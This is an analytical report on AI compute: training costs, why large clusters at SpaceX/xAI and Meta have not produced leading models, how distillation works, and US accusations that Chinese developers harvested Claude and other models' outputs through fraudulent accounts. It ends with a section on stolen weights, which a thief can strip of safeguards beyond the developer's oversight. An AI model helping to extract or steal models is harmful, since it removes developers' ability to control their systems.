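The figure covers pretraining, further training on longer texts, and post-training. As DeepSeek said at the time, it leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. An H800 has the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100, so at $32,000 per H100e, a cluster of 2,048 H800s would cost about $66 million.

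The missing experiments could easily have cost more than the final run. If V3's final run accounted for a share of R&D compute spending similar to the shares Denain and Wu found at three other companies, DeepSeek would have spent roughly $25 million to $58 million on R&D compute in total.

DeepSeek built its later models on V3 instead of training them from scratch. A 2025 paper in *Nature* reported that the additional training for R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, cost $294,000, excluding the cost of V3. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, Epoch AI's estimate of total training compute, quoted in the discussion of Scher's analysis, is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, only about 12% more than V3. A cluster of 1,000 H100e could supply that much compute in about 110 days.

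## Why a large cluster may not produce a leading model

An owner of 100,000 H100e has enough chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's, but the run may still produce a mediocre model. By the end of 2025, SpaceX's AI unit was using about 600,000 H100e and Meta's frontier laboratory about 1 million, and both have trailed the leading developers. Chinese developers with far less compute have stayed only months behind the leaders.

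### What a leading model needs besides chips

Much of a cluster's compute never goes into the finished model, and the losses multiply:

effective compute = compute supplied × share of time on the final run × efficiency of the methods

The compute supplied already accounts for how fully the chips are used, which depends largely on the network connecting them. Chips training one model together must combine their corrections to its weights after each step before starting the next. For a model with a trillion weights, one set of corrections takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per weight. If the links between chips are slow, the chips sit idle while this data is transferred. Faster chips also have to wait for slower ones, so mixing chip generations can lower utilisation.

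The software that coordinates the chips has to be reliable too. Blablová and Rahman (2025) report in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that developers often describe CANN, Huawei's software for its AI chips, as unstable and poorly documented. Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their training code to CANN. A weak network or bad software causes low utilisation and frequent restarts, which an owner can measure in the first days of a training run.

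Gaps in the training data take longer to notice. Developers can collect much of the text for pretraining from the public web, but reinforcement learning also needs environments, which are sets of tasks with a way to check the result. A coding environment, for example, might contain a broken program and tests that pass only when the model has repaired it. The tasks have to be hard enough for the model to learn from, and the checks strict enough that it can't pass by cheating. A developer without good environments may get a model that writes fluently and answers exam questions well but fails at long practical tasks.

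Leading developers keep many of their best methods secret, and a developer without them needs more compute to get the same result. xAI apparently had this problem. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute.

Finding good methods takes skilled staff and many experiments. Staff have to decide which small experiments to run, judge whether the results will hold at a larger scale, and work out why a large run has gone wrong. If they lack experience or chips for experiments, the developer usually has long delays between models and expensive runs that produce models it doesn't want to release.

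Low utilisation and less efficient training methods can outweigh a tenfold advantage in chips. Suppose one developer has a million H100e, reaches 11% utilisation and needs five times as much compute as the best developers for the same result. Its cluster is equivalent to 1,000,000 × 0.11 ÷ 5, or 22,000 H100e at full use with the best methods. A developer with 100,000 H100e, 40% utilisation and the best methods has the equivalent of 40,000, and could train the stronger model in the same time.

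### SpaceX's clusters and its tenants

The 11% in that example is a figure news outlets have reported for xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and merged into SpaceX in February 2026. In 2024, xAI converted a Memphis factory into its first large cluster, Colossus 1, in 122 days. It then built Colossus 2 nearby. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had 110,000 chips running by October 2025, 220,000 by April 2026, and at least 440,000 by June.

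SpaceX then rented out much of this capacity to other AI developers. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 GPUs (the type of AI chip Nvidia makes) and more than 300 megawatts of power. The $1.25 billion monthly price that news reports often give for Colossus 1 covers more than one site. In the share prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX described the agreements as covering capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II". By June they covered about 325,000 GPUs, which would put roughly 100,000 at Colossus 2.

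*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told regulators. The table combines the terms they reported with those of SpaceX's deals with Google (Reuters, *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO*, 2026) and Reflection, a start-up that develops open models (Axios, *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*, 2026).

| Tenant | Monthly payment at the full rate | Hardware | Term |
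|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 terms | $1.25 billion | About 325,000 GPUs | Through May 2029 |
| Anthropic, October 2026 terms | About $3.1 billion | Number of GPUs not given | Into 2029 |
| Google | $920 million | About 110,000 GPUs | October 2026 to June 2029 |
| Reflection | $150 million | GB300 chips | July 2026 through 2029 |

In September, SpaceX's finance chief put the total at $41.1 billion a year after a further contract worth $1.11 billion a month, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026). SpaceX did not name the customer, which may have been Anthropic. Anthropic's monthly payments were due to rise by about $1.85 billion under the October terms.

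It is unclear which site serves Google, but Colossus 2 is the likelier one. Anthropic had already taken all of Colossus 1, and SpaceX installed the first chips at Colossus 2 in two blocks of 110,000, the same number that Google is renting. Wccftech also links the deal to Colossus 2. However, Epoch AI's August list of that site's users includes Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI but not Google. Reuters and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, quote the price, dates and number of GPUs from SpaceX's filing, but not the location.

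### Why Colossus 1 did not suit Grok's training

SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced Grok models across three sites. *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says that engineers ran into delays when they connected Colossus 1 to two sites more than ten miles away, and that ageing network equipment made the delays worse. Colossus 1 also contained several generations of chips, while the other sites mostly used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

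Mixing chip types can reduce a cluster's performance. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites an estimate by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities that Colossus 1 has about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. By a rough calculation, these are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. If engineers gave every chip the same amount of work, the GB200s would have to wait for the older chips, and the cluster would perform like 220,000 H100s, a loss of only 12%.

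Joining the two Colossus sites would have wasted far more computing power. In April 2026, Colossus 2 had about 220,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to 556,000 H100s. If every chip had been given equal work, the two sites together would have performed like 440,000 H100s, so adding Colossus 1 would have made the run slower than using Colossus 2 alone. Engineers can avoid part of this loss by giving faster chips more work, but that makes the software more complicated and doesn't speed up the slow links.

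The calculation also casts doubt on a popular explanation for the 11% utilisation, that Colossus 1 contains a mixture of chips. Tom's Hardware gives this explanation and compares the figure with 40% or more at Meta and Google, but a 12% loss would lower 40% only to about 35%. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) traces the 11% to The Information and applies it to the company's whole stock of chips. Such an average could include idle chips, and a PitchBook analyst told Axios that Grok never gained enough users to fill Colossus 1.

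The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* denies that SpaceX had capacity to spare and attributes the rental to the technical problems alone. Bloomberg's report is consistent with both explanations, since its sources also described the site as underused.

Colossus 1 was good enough to train earlier Grok models. Epoch AI thinks the first chips at Colossus 2 started running about three months after xAI released Grok 4, so xAI almost certainly did that record-sized training run at Colossus 1. The technical problems explain why SpaceX couldn't easily use Colossus 1 in a larger, combined cluster, but they don't show that the site was useless for training.

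In a post that Willison quotes, Musk gave a simpler reason for the lease. He wrote that he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic because SpaceX "had already moved training to Colossus 2". Anthropic needed chips to serve its customers and could use the older site for that. Inference can run on many small groups of chips that don't have to wait for one another, so slow links between the groups matter much less than in training.

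### Whether leasing was the better use of the chips

SpaceX may also have leased its chips because the rent was high. Google's payment of $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs works out to about $11.50 per GPU-hour. If these are Blackwell chips, that is about $4.60 per H100-equivalent hour, roughly three times the rates for three-year contracts in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2, including the site, at $9.1 billion. Google's payments would cover that in about ten months, before electricity and other running costs.

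Grok could hardly have earned as much as the leases. SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of about $6.4 billion, according to *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) cites estimates that Grok had 3% of web traffic to chatbots, against 65% for ChatGPT. Once the leases started, the AI business's revenue grew quickly, reaching $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). That was more than the revenue of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, though it includes sales from Cursor, which SpaceX had bought.

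The Anthropic lease also came at a good time for SpaceX, which was about to sell shares to the public. Analysts told Fortune (2026) that the lease gave SpaceX a well-known customer to show investors.

At first, SpaceX kept the option of taking the chips back. Musk described the Anthropic deal in May as a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. By October, SpaceX had agreed to supply much more capacity, and neither side could give notice before January 2027 on one agreement or March 2027 on the other. A company that expected to soon need most of its chips for its own models would have had less reason to accept those terms.

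Musk himself has said that the company is behind. The New York Times reported in November that he had told staff that renting out computing power made more commercial sense than using all of it on the company's own AI, according to IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026). In August, he briefly renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He also warned that anyone who wasted GPUs could lose their job. On 10 November, he said the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but predicted that Grok 5 would pass it within two or three months.

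An hour on a chip is worth more to a developer whose model attracts many paying customers, so Anthropic could afford to pay more for SpaceX's chips than SpaceX could earn by using them for Grok. Leasing them was probably the better use because SpaceX's own models were behind.

But the leases also make SpaceX a less clear example of a company that had the compute and failed. Since May 2026 it has leased out a large part of its capacity, and it is unclear how much it has kept for Grok, so the leases may partly explain its weak position in late 2026. The evidence from before May is stronger, because xAI had both sites largely to itself and still didn't build a lasting lead.

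### Meta's record since Llama 4

Meta had more compute than xAI and a longer history in AI research. In April 2025, it released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one called Behemoth. Meta entered a special version of Maverick in a popular chatbot ranking, where it did well, but the version it released to the public ranked far lower. Meta then postponed Behemoth.

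The amount of compute Meta owned says little about how much it put into these models. Meta gave Behemoth's size as 288 billion active weights and the training data for Llama 4 as more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth trained on about that much text, the usual formula gives:

6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about a tenth of Grok 4's training compute. Meta said it used 32,000 GPUs for the run, a small part of what it owned. Llama 4 is therefore good evidence that a company can own a huge number of chips without having a leading model, but weaker evidence about what happens when a company uses most of its chips to train one model.

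Meta responded by spending on training data and talent, which chips don't provide. In June 2025, it paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. It also offered researchers at rival companies very large pay packages. The Scale AI investment alone would have bought around 450,000 H100e at about $32,000 each.

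The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta said that its new training methods could match Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute. If so, the new methods helped Meta as much as having ten times as many chips would have. Muse Spark was a large improvement on Llama 4, but Meta acknowledged that the model still had weaknesses in coding and long tasks.

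By July 2026, Meta was also in talks to lease computing power to Anthropic in a deal worth up to $10 billion over two years, according to a Reuters report that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites.

### Chinese developers on much less compute

Chinese companies stay close to the frontier although they own only about a twentieth of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with only about 1% of the compute used to train Grok 4.

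Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia shows how large the difference in hardware can be. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at 81,000 H100e in August 2026, about 7% of Colossus 2's at the time. By late October, Colossus 2 had grown by about a third, reducing the share to 5–6%. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, still less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 had in October 2026.

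Horinger's chips are also less power-efficient. The site needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, compared with 0.85 at Colossus 2. The chips are probably harder to use together too, because they are a mix of two Huawei Ascend models and the working capacity is spread over three buildings in two zones. At 40% utilisation, 81,000 H100e could supply about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, half the compute used to train Grok 4. But the training runs that Huawei had disclosed by July 2025 used only several thousand Ascend chips each, according to Blablová and Rahman.

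Sites like Horinger may have contributed little to the leading Chinese models. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. In 2024, Chinese buyers legally received about a million Nvidia GPUs, while Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. These figures are old, and Huawei has expanded since. Still, Horinger is better evidence of how much hardware China can build than of how much compute went into any one model.

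OpenAI's R&D compute budget was more than 20 times Z.ai's, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind the best closed models on short cybersecurity tasks. Z.ai has probably increased its spending since then, but OpenAI has too.

Chinese developers have come close to the frontier with much less compute, partly because a follower can copy what has worked for others and train its models on the outputs of stronger ones. They may also have more compute than the ownership figures suggest, because they can rent it abroad. Even with these advantages, their open-weight models have remained behind the best closed ones, so their progress does not show that a developer can lead with much less compute.

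### How much compute still matters

By late 2026, the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each of these companies also used more compute than Meta or SpaceXAI, the other two developers in Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. This fits Mertens and colleagues' finding that training compute explains most of the performance at the frontier.

Five companies is a very small sample, though. Even if compute were unrelated to success, there would be a one in ten chance that the three leaders were also the three largest users of compute.

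Having good models also helps a company get compute. Anthropic is renting chips from SpaceX because demand for Claude exceeds what it could otherwise serve, and it pays for them with money from customers and investors. Its large share of compute is therefore partly a result of having good models. A count of chips at a single date can't show whether the good models or the compute came first.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its models had improved at a steady rate on an internal index but that Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend. It credited more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Comparing models within one company is useful because many of the staff and methods stay the same from one model to the next. But Google DeepMind did not say how much each of the two causes contributed.

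The SpaceX and Meta cases are enough to disprove the claim that a large cluster guarantees a leading model. They don't establish how much of the shortfall came from the network, the data, the methods or the staff, because those all differed at the same time. They also don't establish how often large clusters disappoint their owners, because journalists pay more attention to a famous company's failure than to a cluster that works as planned.

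Grok 5 should help explain why SpaceX has not produced a leading model. In May 2026, SpaceX was already training it at Colossus 2, which has newer and more uniform hardware than Colossus 1. If Grok 5 takes the lead, Colossus 1's older hardware and network will look like a large part of the problem. If it falls short, data, methods or staff will become more likely explanations, unless SpaceX has leased out too many of the chips it needed.

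## What training on a stronger model's outputs adds

Distillation has helped Chinese developers stay close to the frontier, and the training takes little enough compute to run on a small cluster. The resulting model can nearly match its teacher on the kinds of tasks it was trained on, but it often does worse on harder or unfamiliar ones.

### How a student model learns from a teacher

Distillation starts with a set of tasks, such as maths problems or faulty programs, and a strong model's answers to them. The developer usually removes answers that fail a check, then trains a weaker model, the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token. For each answer, the training software tries to reduce:

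loss = −Σ log *p*(next token in the teacher's answer)

Here *p* is the probability the student assigns to the token the teacher produced. Pretraining uses the same calculation on far more text.

Many developers then continue with reinforcement learning. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in his Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the teacher's answers can't replace this stage. The student has to make its own attempts at each task, and generating them takes most of the compute.

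In a more informative method, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher grades every token. The software compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token:

loss = Σ D(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities)

*D* is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The method needs the teacher's full list of probabilities, which the interfaces of closed models don't provide, so it mainly suits developers who hold the teacher's weights. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that most frontier laboratories now use it on their own models. These laboratories train separate expert models in maths, code and agentic tasks, then distil them into one model.

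### Why the student's weights differ from the teacher's

The student keeps its own network design and starts from its own weights. Training adjusts those weights until the student's answers resemble the teacher's. The answers don't reveal the teacher's weights, and many different sets of weights can produce the same text. The two models don't have to be similar in size. DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token, while one of its students has 1.5 billion in total.

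The student also learns only from the behaviour in the collected answers. If none of those answers address legal questions, the student gains little of the teacher's legal knowledge.

Nobody has publicly shown that a frontier model's full weights can be recovered through an app or API. A buyer who distils a closed model therefore gets an approximation of it rather than the exact copy that stealing the weights would provide.

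### What students learn well

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which gives a good picture of how much a student model can learn from a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the text needed at around 4 billion tokens. In the table, AIME is a competition maths test, MATH is an easier one, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The last column assumes one pass through 4 billion tokens at 40% utilisation.

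| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA | Training time on 16 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | – |
| 32-billion student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 33 hours |
| 14-billion student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 15 hours |
| 7-billion student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 7 hours |
| 1.5-billion student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 2 hours |

Even the smallest example cluster could train the largest of these students in a day and a half. Generating the text with an open-weight teacher would also be cheap. Kimi K3 costs about 50 cents per million tokens in large batches, so 4 billion tokens would cost about $2,000.

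The 7-billion-parameter student reaches 95% of R1's score on MATH but only about 70% on the two harder tests, so a buyer who looked only at the MATH score would badly overestimate the student's capability.

A very narrow task needs even less. In *StepGap* (2026), a student with 7 billion weights learned to check whether the evidence supports each step of an argument. Training took two hours on one H100 and $8 of access to the teacher, and the student reached 87% of the teacher's score. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) trained a student with 8 billion weights to predict which passages readers pay attention to, using five frontier models' scores for 10,000 documents. The student achieved 90% of the five models' combined advantage over a simple baseline and matched the best of the five.

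*Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* also tried a student with 150 million weights, which kept only 63% of that advantage.

Training on a stronger model's written reasoning helps more than training on its final answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on outputs from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On GSM8K, a test of school maths, the model scored 3% after training on questions and answers only, and 52–55% after training on the frontier models' reasoning. On the harder MATH test, reasoning raised the score only from 11% to 12–16%. The untrained model scored about 1% on both tests, perhaps partly because it didn't give its answers in the expected form, so question-and-answer training is the better baseline.

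Student models may learn the style of reasoning more than the facts in it. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) trained some students on reasoning that led to correct answers and others on reasoning that led to wrong ones. The two groups ended up similar internally, and both differed from the original model.

Small datasets can work partly because the student model already has much of the knowledge and mainly learns to use it in longer, more careful steps. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), summarising earlier research, reported that small, high-quality datasets are often enough, but that the teacher's performance limits how well the student can perform.

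Newer experiments have found exceptions to that ceiling. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student learned maths from a smaller expert model. The student's score on science questions rose from 38.9% to 54.4%, above the expert's 51.8%. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), one student overtook its teacher on long maths problems.

### Where students fall short

A distilled model can score well on familiar tasks but get worse at others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, distilled Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-8B using three sets of maths problems. On tests similar to most of the training problems, the smaller model reached 99.34% of the larger model's score. On competition problems, its score fell by about 3 percentage points, even though the larger model was better at these.

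They found a milder version of this in a small, tightly controlled experiment. A student model with 100 million weights learned from a teacher trained on problems with 11 to 14 steps. On problems of that length, the student gained 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement. On problems with 15 to 17 steps, it gained only 76% to 86%.

Skills learned separately may not combine well either. Wang and colleagues trained one student on both coding and reading long documents. It improved on tests of each skill but did about as well as before on coding tasks that involved long documents. Across three such pairs of skills, students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher on the combined tasks.

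Narrow training data is probably a large part of the problem. Models trained by reinforcement learning on the same kind of narrow maths data lost even more on the harder tests, an average of 11.4 points compared with 8.6 for students distilled from them. When Wang and colleagues used broader data and a more capable teacher, the losses disappeared. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) studied distillation during pretraining, where the text is much more varied, and found larger gains on unfamiliar text than on text like the training data.

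The student's starting point may also matter. The student in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* trained only on maths, but its science score started low, with plenty of room to improve, and rose a great deal. Its score for following instructions slipped only from 26.3% to 25.9%. Wang and colleagues' student already averaged about 79% on the competition problems, so its score had further to fall.

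A student model can also pick up its teacher's faults. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) used science models from another family to train Qwen3-8B. An overspecialised teacher gave the student its best score on the target task but made it much worse at other tasks.

A chip owner who wants to distil a model should collect varied examples and test the student model on harder tasks than those it was trained on.

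### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can let a developer nearly match a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The reduction can be much larger for a single skill.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence on how much distillation adds is thin. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons. OpenAI's "mini" models are another clue. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

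If distillation makes a cluster of 1,000 H100e five times as effective, and better methods also cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the owner could match Grok 4 after about 3.2 years, rather than 4.6 without distillation. This is probably optimistic, because developers have already used distillation in some of the models behind the estimates of yearly progress, so the calculation counts part of the gain twice.

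Distillation can also use more compute than it saves. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) compared on-policy distillation with ordinary reinforcement learning for a student with 4 billion weights. No outside teacher transferred its skills efficiently, and the students generally did worse than with reinforcement learning alone. Students came closer to their teacher when the two models already had similar predictions for the next token. It therefore makes sense for an owner to test a teacher on a small scale before paying for a large set of its answers.

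### What Composer 2.5 took to train

Composer 2.5, a coding model that Cursor released in May 2026, shows how much a developer can improve an open-weight model. Cursor started with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion for each token. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company trained the previous version, Composer 2, on a large body of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in environments that closely resembled Cursor's product.

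According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company reused the same base model and used 25 times as many artificial tasks. In one kind of task, the model must rebuild a feature missing from a working program, and the program's own tests check the result.

The table combines scores from the technical report and from Cursor's *Composer*, the company's product page.

| Model | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
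|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (base) | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 2 | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.8% | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 82.7% |

Part of the first improvement may come from the test setup. Cursor measured Kimi K2.5 with its own software, but Moonshot reported 73.0% for the same model on SWE-bench Multilingual, almost as high as Composer 2's score.

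Composer 2.5 also ranked near the top in independent tests. It scored 63 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, behind Opus 4.7 with 67 and GPT-5.5 with 65, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The article describes Composer 2.5 as a specialist, so these results don't show that a developer could match closed models across all kinds of work in the same way.

They also do not show what distilling a closed model would add. Cursor used a form of distillation, but the teacher was Composer itself, given a hint about how to avoid a mistake. Cursor did not disclose which model created the artificial tasks.

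Cursor's compute can be estimated from the base model's. Kimi K2, from which Moonshot developed K2.5, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026):

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a Cursor chart that attributes 7.5% of Composer 2.5's compute to Kimi K2, 7.5% to the additional training for K2.5, and 85% to Cursor. The total would then be about 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, including about 3.4 × 10^25 from Cursor. Epoch AI's separate estimate of 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for K2.5 gives almost the same total. A rough estimate in elie's *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute* (2026) implies a total of about 6.7 × 10^25.

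The next table shows which example clusters could supply that much compute. It also includes a much smaller job, training a model the size of K2.5 on 400 billion tokens of a teacher's answers. The first two time columns assume 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. The last assumes 10% utilisation, which is more typical of reinforcement learning.

| Example cluster (H100e) | 400 billion tokens of answers | Cursor's share of Composer 2.5 | The same at 10% utilisation |
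|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Too little memory | Too little memory | Too little memory |
| 1,000 | 2 days | 2.7 years | 11 years |
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 98 days | 13 months |
| 100,000 | Under an hour | 10 days | 39 days |
| 1,000,000 | Minutes | 1 day | 4 days |

Training all of K2.5's weights takes about 17 terabytes of memory, assuming a typical 16 bytes per weight. That requires more than 200 H100s. Someone with 16 H100s could instead train a smaller model or just an adapter.

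A cluster of 10,000 H100e, which would cost about $320 million, is therefore a realistic size for repeating Cursor's work. Renting would be much cheaper for a single project. At $1.50 per H100-hour, the compute would cost about $35 million at 40% utilisation and $140 million at 10%. Cursor trained at 8 bits and partly at 4, which could lower these costs, but failed experiments would raise them.

An owner of 1,000 H100e could finish the imitation stage in days, but in 90 days could supply only about a tenth of the compute Cursor used. That may still be enough for a narrower speciality or a smaller base model.

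The chips don't all have to be in one place. Cursor spread Composer 2's training over three regions. Clusters in the United States and Europe generated the model's attempts and downloaded only the changes to its weights, a few gigabytes per update. But Cursor also had the software to run hundreds of thousands of separate coding environments, and a buyer of chips would have to build or rent something similar.

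Cursor also had Moonshot's agreement. Willison quotes Moonshot's statement that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership".

Cursor is working with SpaceXAI to train its next model from scratch on Colossus 2, with ten times the total compute. By the estimate above, that is about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the compute used to train Grok 4.

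### The dispute over Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. That month, Google also reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek had systematically collected its models' outputs. In an April memo, the White House accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale" distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

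Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), went further in a joint advisory on 8 September. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have taken "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The advisory accuses the companies of extracting "functionalities and capabilities", which is different from obtaining weights.

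The next day, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Chinese officials had given a different answer in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. Reuters reported this in November, citing a US official, in a story AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

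Distillation is a standard technique, and the American agencies call it legitimate and useful in research. They object to how the companies obtained access and used the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones, so a buyer who plans to distil a closed model needs to read its terms first.

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

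It is much less clear how far distillation explains the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls it essential to the rise of Chinese models. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that it gives a useful head start in reasoning but that Chinese laboratories would not slow down much without it.

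Interconnects estimates that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges with Claude totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. That is at most about 3% of the text used to pretrain Kimi K2, but a token of a strong model's work on a hard task is far more useful for training than a token of ordinary web text.

The effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges is harder to judge. Interconnects expected it to be negligible. But if these exchanges were as long as the others, they would contain 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, and about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into much smaller models. A developer that already has strong reasoning models would probably gain much less from the same amount.

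The advisory lists GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. But all three came out months after the original versions of R1 and V3, so they could only have contributed to later updates.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* suggests that independent labs rely on distillation because they lack good data, while labs inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. The advisory includes Alibaba, which shows that a large company may distil too, but not that it depends on distillation.

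Washington probably overstates the role of distillation. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 1% of Grok 4's compute, and a several-fold saving from distillation would explain only a small part of that difference. The rest has to come from better methods, a more efficient design, or lower capability. But distillation could still account for much of the progress in particular skills, such as agentic coding, which both Moonshot and MiniMax targeted.

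A developer that relies on distillation also has to keep collecting new answers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If American developers kept their strongest models private, as Epoch AI suggests they might, competitors could distill only the weaker models they sold.

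## How well frontier weights are protected against theft

Distillation yields an approximation of a closed model, but someone who steals the weights has the model itself, which could be one the developer has never released. OpenAI and Anthropic can probably protect their weights from most criminals. They probably can't keep out the most capable governments, and Anthropic says this about its own security.

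### What a thief gets and what a thief still needs

Copying a model's weights takes none of the compute used to train it. A cluster of 1,000 H100e would need about 40 years to match Grok 4's training compute, but it could run a stolen model the size of Kimi K3 as soon as the software worked. The thief could also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer couldn't see how the copy was used or switch it off.

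The US research organisation RAND (2024) lists only two things a thief needs to use stolen weights freely: computing power to run the model, and the model's architecture (the design of its network). The architecture is hard to keep secret, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

Buying chips would let a thief run stolen model weights. Eight GB300s could be enough for a model like K3. The thief could rent chips instead, but the cloud company would then have a customer record and could end the service.

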